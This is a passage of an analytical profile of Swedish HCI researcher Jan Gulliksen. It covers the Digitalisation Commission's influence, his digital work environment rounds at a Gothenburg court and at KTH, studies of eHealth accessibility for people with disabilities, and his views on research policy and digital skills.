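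The school strategy took up the main idea of the 2014 report. The strategy's central term, "adequate digital competence", is close to the basic skill that the commission had wanted in the curricula. Fransson, Lindberg and Olofsson show in *Adequate digital competence* that what counts as adequate depends on the time, the setting and who is interpreting the term. The commission deserves some credit for putting the idea on the government's agenda, but the industry had been campaigning for much the same changes.

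The Lund researchers also found the commission's arguments in KTH's digitalisation policy. This is weak evidence of wider influence, because KTH adopted the policy in 2020, when Gulliksen was its vice president for digitalisation.

It is unclear whether the government ever ordered the review of labour and consumer law. The commission had asked only for an inquiry, so even if the government had accepted the proposal in full, another report would have come before any change in the law.

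The counties' digital agendas moved faster. By September 2015, 14 of the 21 counties had adopted one, up from five the previous October, and all 14 thought it had led to more activity. The commission followed this work and shared what the counties had learned, but the government had invited the counties to take part before the commission existed. The survey behind these findings also relied heavily on insiders. Of the 316 respondents, 84% represented municipalities, regional bodies or county boards, and only about 5% came from business or universities.

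The best-known reform of the period, a new Agency for Digital Government, had a different origin. The government announced the agency in its budget bill for 2018 and planned to open it on 1 September that year (Expertgruppen för digitala investeringar, 2018). A separate inquiry had described the government's recent initiatives as a "reboot" of policy on digital public services and had based its own proposals on them (SOU, 2017). The agency suited the commission's general aims, since the commission had argued for a lasting national function. But the commission wanted support for digitalisation across society, and its original directive had left e-government to another body.

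### Digital Champion, council member and EU adviser

While he chaired the commission, Gulliksen was also Digital Champion of Sweden, the country's representative in a European Commission network that promoted digitalisation. The Digitalisation Commission's reports name him in the role in December 2015 and December 2016. These mentions do not establish when he took the role, or whether and when he left it.

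When the commission's work ended in 2016, the government replaced it with the Digitalisation Council, which Gulliksen also joined. The council continued the work of advising the government on digitalisation but did not have to produce SOU reports. By 2024 the government was getting such advice elsewhere. When it began to review its digital policy, it asked the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) for the groundwork, which the agency delivered in October 2024 as *Ett samhälle i förändring*, with a view to priorities for 2025 to 2030. This does not show when the council closed or when Gulliksen left it, so a profile that still lists him as a member needs dated confirmation.

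Gulliksen was a member of the EU's high-level expert group on digital transformation and labour markets, which finished its work with a final report in April 2019.

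## Current research and public views on accessibility, work and AI

Gulliksen remains a professor of human-computer interaction at KTH. KTH's *Publikationer av Jan Gulliksen*, updated on 15 November 2026, lists four journal articles from that year, all with other researchers as lead authors. Three are about accessibility and the fourth is about advanced digital skills.

Gulliksen works in the Division of Media Technology and Interaction Design at KTH, according to his Digital Futures profile. He led a project on how digitalisation could help students and teachers with cognitive disabilities, which the profile seems to list as completed. He also runs a course on human-centred technology for people with disabilities and teaches introductory HCI and research methods, according to KTH's staff profile.

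### Inspecting software as part of the work environment

The Uppsala projects had shown how easily organisations drop usability work when a deadline approaches or the researchers leave. Gulliksen later tried to make it part of Swedish employers' existing duty to look for health risks at work, assess them, deal with them and check that the measures helped. *IT health and safety inspection*, a guide from SULF, the union for university teachers and researchers, treats digital tools as covered by this duty.

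The idea of inspecting software in this way came from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, where staff began to examine how digital tools affected their colleagues' work. *Digital arbetsmiljö*, a 2015 report by Gulliksen, Lantz and colleagues for the Swedish Work Environment Authority, already listed "IT safety rounds" among its terms. Gulliksen described a fuller method in *Digital Work Environment Rounds*, a 2021 conference paper he wrote alone. *Digital Arbetsmiljö som en del i det Systematiska ArbetsMiljö-arbetet på KTH*, by Gulliksen, Visén and colleagues, reprints the paper with their own account of a trial at the university.

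In a usability round, three or four people visit an employee and go through a checklist while the employee works. The team usually includes a manager, a safety representative and someone from IT. They observe the work and ask questions, as the Uppsala group had done in the 1990s. Afterwards the team ranks the problems and decides who should deal with each. The checklist comes from a Swedish technical specification for usability rounds, published in February 2021 and edited by Åke Walldius, a frequent co-author of Gulliksen's. The trials contributed to the specification's revision.

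Gulliksen relied on two parts of Swedish law as it stood in 2021. Under the Work Environment Act, employees have a say in how their work is designed, and work should offer variation, social contact and a degree of self-determination. A more specific 1998 regulation on screen work required software to suit the task and the user, be easy to use and give feedback. It also barred employers from using software to monitor people without their knowledge.

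In 2000, Göransson and Gulliksen wondered whether an employee could sue over an unusable system. By 2021, Gulliksen acknowledged that people rarely used these rules to sue. He saw them mainly as an argument to use inside an organisation, since employers want to obey the law. He thought the 1998 regulation urgently needed modernising and wanted the authority to make the digital work environment a core part of the rules.

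I think this relies heavily on the legal duty. Gulliksen himself cites a 2003 evaluation in which only about 40% of employers said systematic work environment management was in place and working well. About as many found that it took too much administration. If so many employers were struggling with the ordinary inspections, adding another inspection would not necessarily get the software fixed.

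### Trials at a court and at KTH

The Administrative Court of Gothenburg tried the method first. Gulliksen began with eight half-hour visits to staff, from judges to people in the registry, and used what he saw to prepare a training session for the whole court in late 2019. Managers, HR and IT staff, a workplace safety officer and a union appointee then spent two days adapting the checklist. They listed the problems they expected to find, each cast up to 15 votes for the most important criteria, and removed 30% of the questions, checking that the rest still covered those problems. They worried that people would not speak freely in front of their own manager, so they arranged for a different manager to attend.

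The court held four trial rounds. The most serious problem was Vera, the national case-handling system. The Swedish National Courts Administration had designed it for courts in general, and it suited this one badly. The departments also worked in very different ways. Many employees had stopped reporting faults because earlier reports had led to no change, while the IT department said it could easily have fixed many of the faults if anyone had told it about them.

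Participants thought they would save between 10 and 60 minutes a day if their IT worked as well as possible. Gulliksen saw possible cost savings in this, but the figures are guesses by a handful of people at one court. Most were glad that someone had listened to them. One criticised the session for turning into an interview, which left no chance to show the problems on screen.

The court decided to include the method in its annual work environment routine. It planned to send the checklist out widely and then interview selected employees in more depth. The paper's follow-up was too short to show how many faults the court corrected. The court could use a round to gather evidence about Vera, but only the national administration could change the system.

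KTH's trial in 2021 had 11 rounds with HR staff who handled recruitment and academic appointments, at the central administration and two schools. The project group chose HR partly because its staff already knew about safety rounds and were unlikely to resist, but acknowledged that HR might not represent other kinds of work. Because of the pandemic, each employee joined a Zoom meeting and set up a phone to film their desk from behind. The inspectors could not see the employee and the shared screen at the same time, and the rounds became more like interviews. Gulliksen and colleagues concluded that they had observed far too little, though what they did observe was very clear. For instance, one employee showed them what it was like to be logged out of a system repeatedly.

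The main finding at KTH was that the whole collection of systems caused the difficulty. Staff often had to copy data between systems and then spent a lot of time correcting the errors. Logins and security measures slowed them down, and the old HR system was especially troublesome. Staff were very positive about IT support but unsure what they could ask it to do.

The group recommended repeating the rounds every year and proposed three ways of organising them. The central HR department could choose the subject and coordinate teams in each school. This would give the method the best chance of lasting, but it would take more of the department's time and might feel imposed. The schools could instead run the rounds themselves, either to a common plan or in whatever form they had the resources for, with a greater risk that some would not hold them. The group also advised KTH to make the work independent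 of the vice president for digitalisation. KTH announced the end of that post in 2023.

The rounds were poorly suited to identifying accessibility problems. An employee without a disability could hardly say what obstacles a disabled colleague would meet, and one with a disability might find the questions too personal to answer in front of a manager and several colleagues. In much of his other research since 2021, Gulliksen has gathered information directly from people with disabilities.

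### Who can use online health care

Swedes can book appointments, read medical advice and use personal health services through 1177.se, the national health portal. During the pandemic, the health service encouraged people to use these services instead of visiting in person. In *Accessibility of eHealth Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025), Pettersson, Johansson and six colleagues, including Gulliksen, examined whether people with disabilities could use them.

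The researchers used two surveys, from 2019 and 2021, developed from a 2017 questionnaire on internet use. People with disabilities helped word the questions, and participants could answer online, on paper, by phone or in person, with sign language or pictograms if they needed them. The researchers found participants through disability networks and asked them to pass the survey on. They then mailed it to people of the same age, gender and county from the general population. The 2019 survey had 1,631 participants with an impairment and 1,084 without, and the 2021 survey had 1,410 and 1,223.

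Use of online health services rose between the surveys, but people with impairments still used most of them less and found them harder to use. Among those who answered the question in 2021, 27% of people with impairments and 13% of those without found the logged-in services on 1177.se difficult. The share who found digital identification difficult fell from 16% to 9% among people with impairments and from 4% to 1% among those without.

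Video appointments were the exception. Before the pandemic, 9% of each group had used them. During it, 29% of people with impairments did, against 19% of the others, and the increase was greatest among people with impairments of attention, planning and memory. Pettersson and colleagues thought it plausible that these patients had switched because their usual face-to-face care was disrupted, so the figures do not necessarily mean video suited them better.

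Cognitive accessibility is how easily people can understand a service, remember what to do and find their way through it. In 2021, the odds that people with intellectual impairments used the logged-in services on 1177.se were about a fifth of those for people without impairments, after adjustment for age and gender. Logging in required digital identification, which they were also much more likely to find difficult. Clear language on the pages behind the login doesn't help people who can't log in. Helpful adaptations, according to the researchers, include an intuitive structure, large icons, important items at the top of the page and the option of having another person take part.

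The consequences were serious because Swedish authorities considered people with intellectual impairments at risk of severe COVID-19. This group was supposed to keep away from others more strictly than most people, but struggled with the online services that would have made this easier. Pettersson and colleagues recommended combining online care with help from staff, or keeping ordinary services alongside it.

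The difference between the groups is convincing, but its exact size and how it changed are less certain. People who answer a survey distributed through networks may be better with computers than others with the same impairments, so the study may underestimate the problem. The researchers also did not adjust for income or education, which differed greatly between the groups. In the second survey, the general population received questionnaires in March 2022, about seven months after the other group had finished, and may have taken up more online services in the meantime.

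The study also found that 1177.se had become harder to use, which the researchers suggested might be a sign of "forced digitalization". But the 2019 survey asked one question about the portal, while the 2021 survey asked two, which the researchers combined. Some of the increase in reported difficulty may come from giving people a second chance to mention a problem.

### From measuring the gap to designing with users

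Johansson, Gulliksen and Catharina Gustavsson published a 2021 study of how people with disabilities in Sweden used the internet, smartphones, computers and tablets. In 2025 Jonsson, Gustavsson, Gulliksen and Johansson examined whether Swedish public health care providers met EU requirements for accessibility statements, in which public bodies explain how far their websites comply with the rules. Pettersson and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that health websites have failed accessibility assessments.

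Pettersson and colleagues suggested that involving users in design could bring benefits beyond those of the official standards. Their survey did not test this, but two of the articles from 2026 are about such work. Jonsson and colleagues presented a case study in which participants helped design a prototype to make an online health service easier to understand. Johansson and colleagues explored what online collaboration requires for everyone to take part in design. The 2003 principles depend on this, since a person who cannot follow the meeting or use its software cannot meaningfully take part. Gulliksen wrote in 2015 with Johansson and Ann Lantz about how people with mental and cognitive disabilities could participate.

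Another 2026 article, led by A. Mohamed, is about putting accessibility strategies into practice, which was also part of Gulliksen's job as vice president.

### Public arguments about research and society

Gulliksen set out his views on research policy in *Incorporating Europe's values in future research* (2019), a short article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of an international computing society. He had served on an EU expert group on getting more out of European research funding, which had argued that Europe should spend 3% of its GDP on research. The article puts actual spending at 2.03% for Europe and 3.26% for Sweden.

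Gulliksen argued that research increasingly involved "wicked" problems, which researchers cannot isolate and test one piece at a time. He therefore wanted technical and medical projects to include the social sciences and humanities from the start. He also wanted members of the public to take part, by sharing data or joining projects meant to bring about change. He had long made a similar argument about software.

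He saw Europe's commitment to participation, gender equality and low corruption as a strength for its research, but the article gives little evidence for this. It reports that Europe has 7% of the world's population and produces about 30% of its scientific publications, although Europe's high-tech industries and patent applications were growing more slowly than those of the United States. He wrote that Europe had to find out what was holding innovation back, but he did not discuss whether any of the values he praised might be part of the reason.

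His most concrete prediction was that people would spend 10–20% of their working time, or half a day to a full day each week, learning new skills throughout their careers. The 2019 article includes neither a date for this nor a way of paying for so much study.

In 2023 Gulliksen presented another paper of his own, *Why We Do What We Do*, at the INTERACT conference, on HCI and its impact on society. He and Johansson have also written a manuscript on whether ordinary smart technology can help people leave homelessness.

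### AI and new skills

Gulliksen was the guest on episode 75 of the AIAW (Artificial Intelligence After Work) Podcast on 7 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the episode description, he has advised Sweden's digitalisation minister on digital transformation and AI through the Digitalisation Council. The description lists his subjects, including digital work environments, accessibility and technology for homeless people, but does not give his opinions on AI. Neither it nor the 2019 article contains a statement by him on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

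The draft checklist for the court's trial of digital work environment rounds had a category on AI, but the participants left it out because they judged that AI fell outside the work they were inspecting. Their decision shows how much a round depends on the people who adapt the checklist. A workplace that has since introduced AI tools would have good reason to put the category back.

Gulliksen co-authored two recent studies of how people can acquire new digital skills. The first, a 2025 article led by H.-H. Hachem, is about a Swedish university that gave credit for a mass-market online course on AI. The article calls this an innovation, but it is also a small step towards the certifying role that the Digitalisation Commission had feared for universities. The second, led by T. K. Osborne, is a 2026 review of research on upskilling for advanced digitalisation. It follows a 2022 article, led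 by M. Wiggberg, on which skills digital transformation requires.
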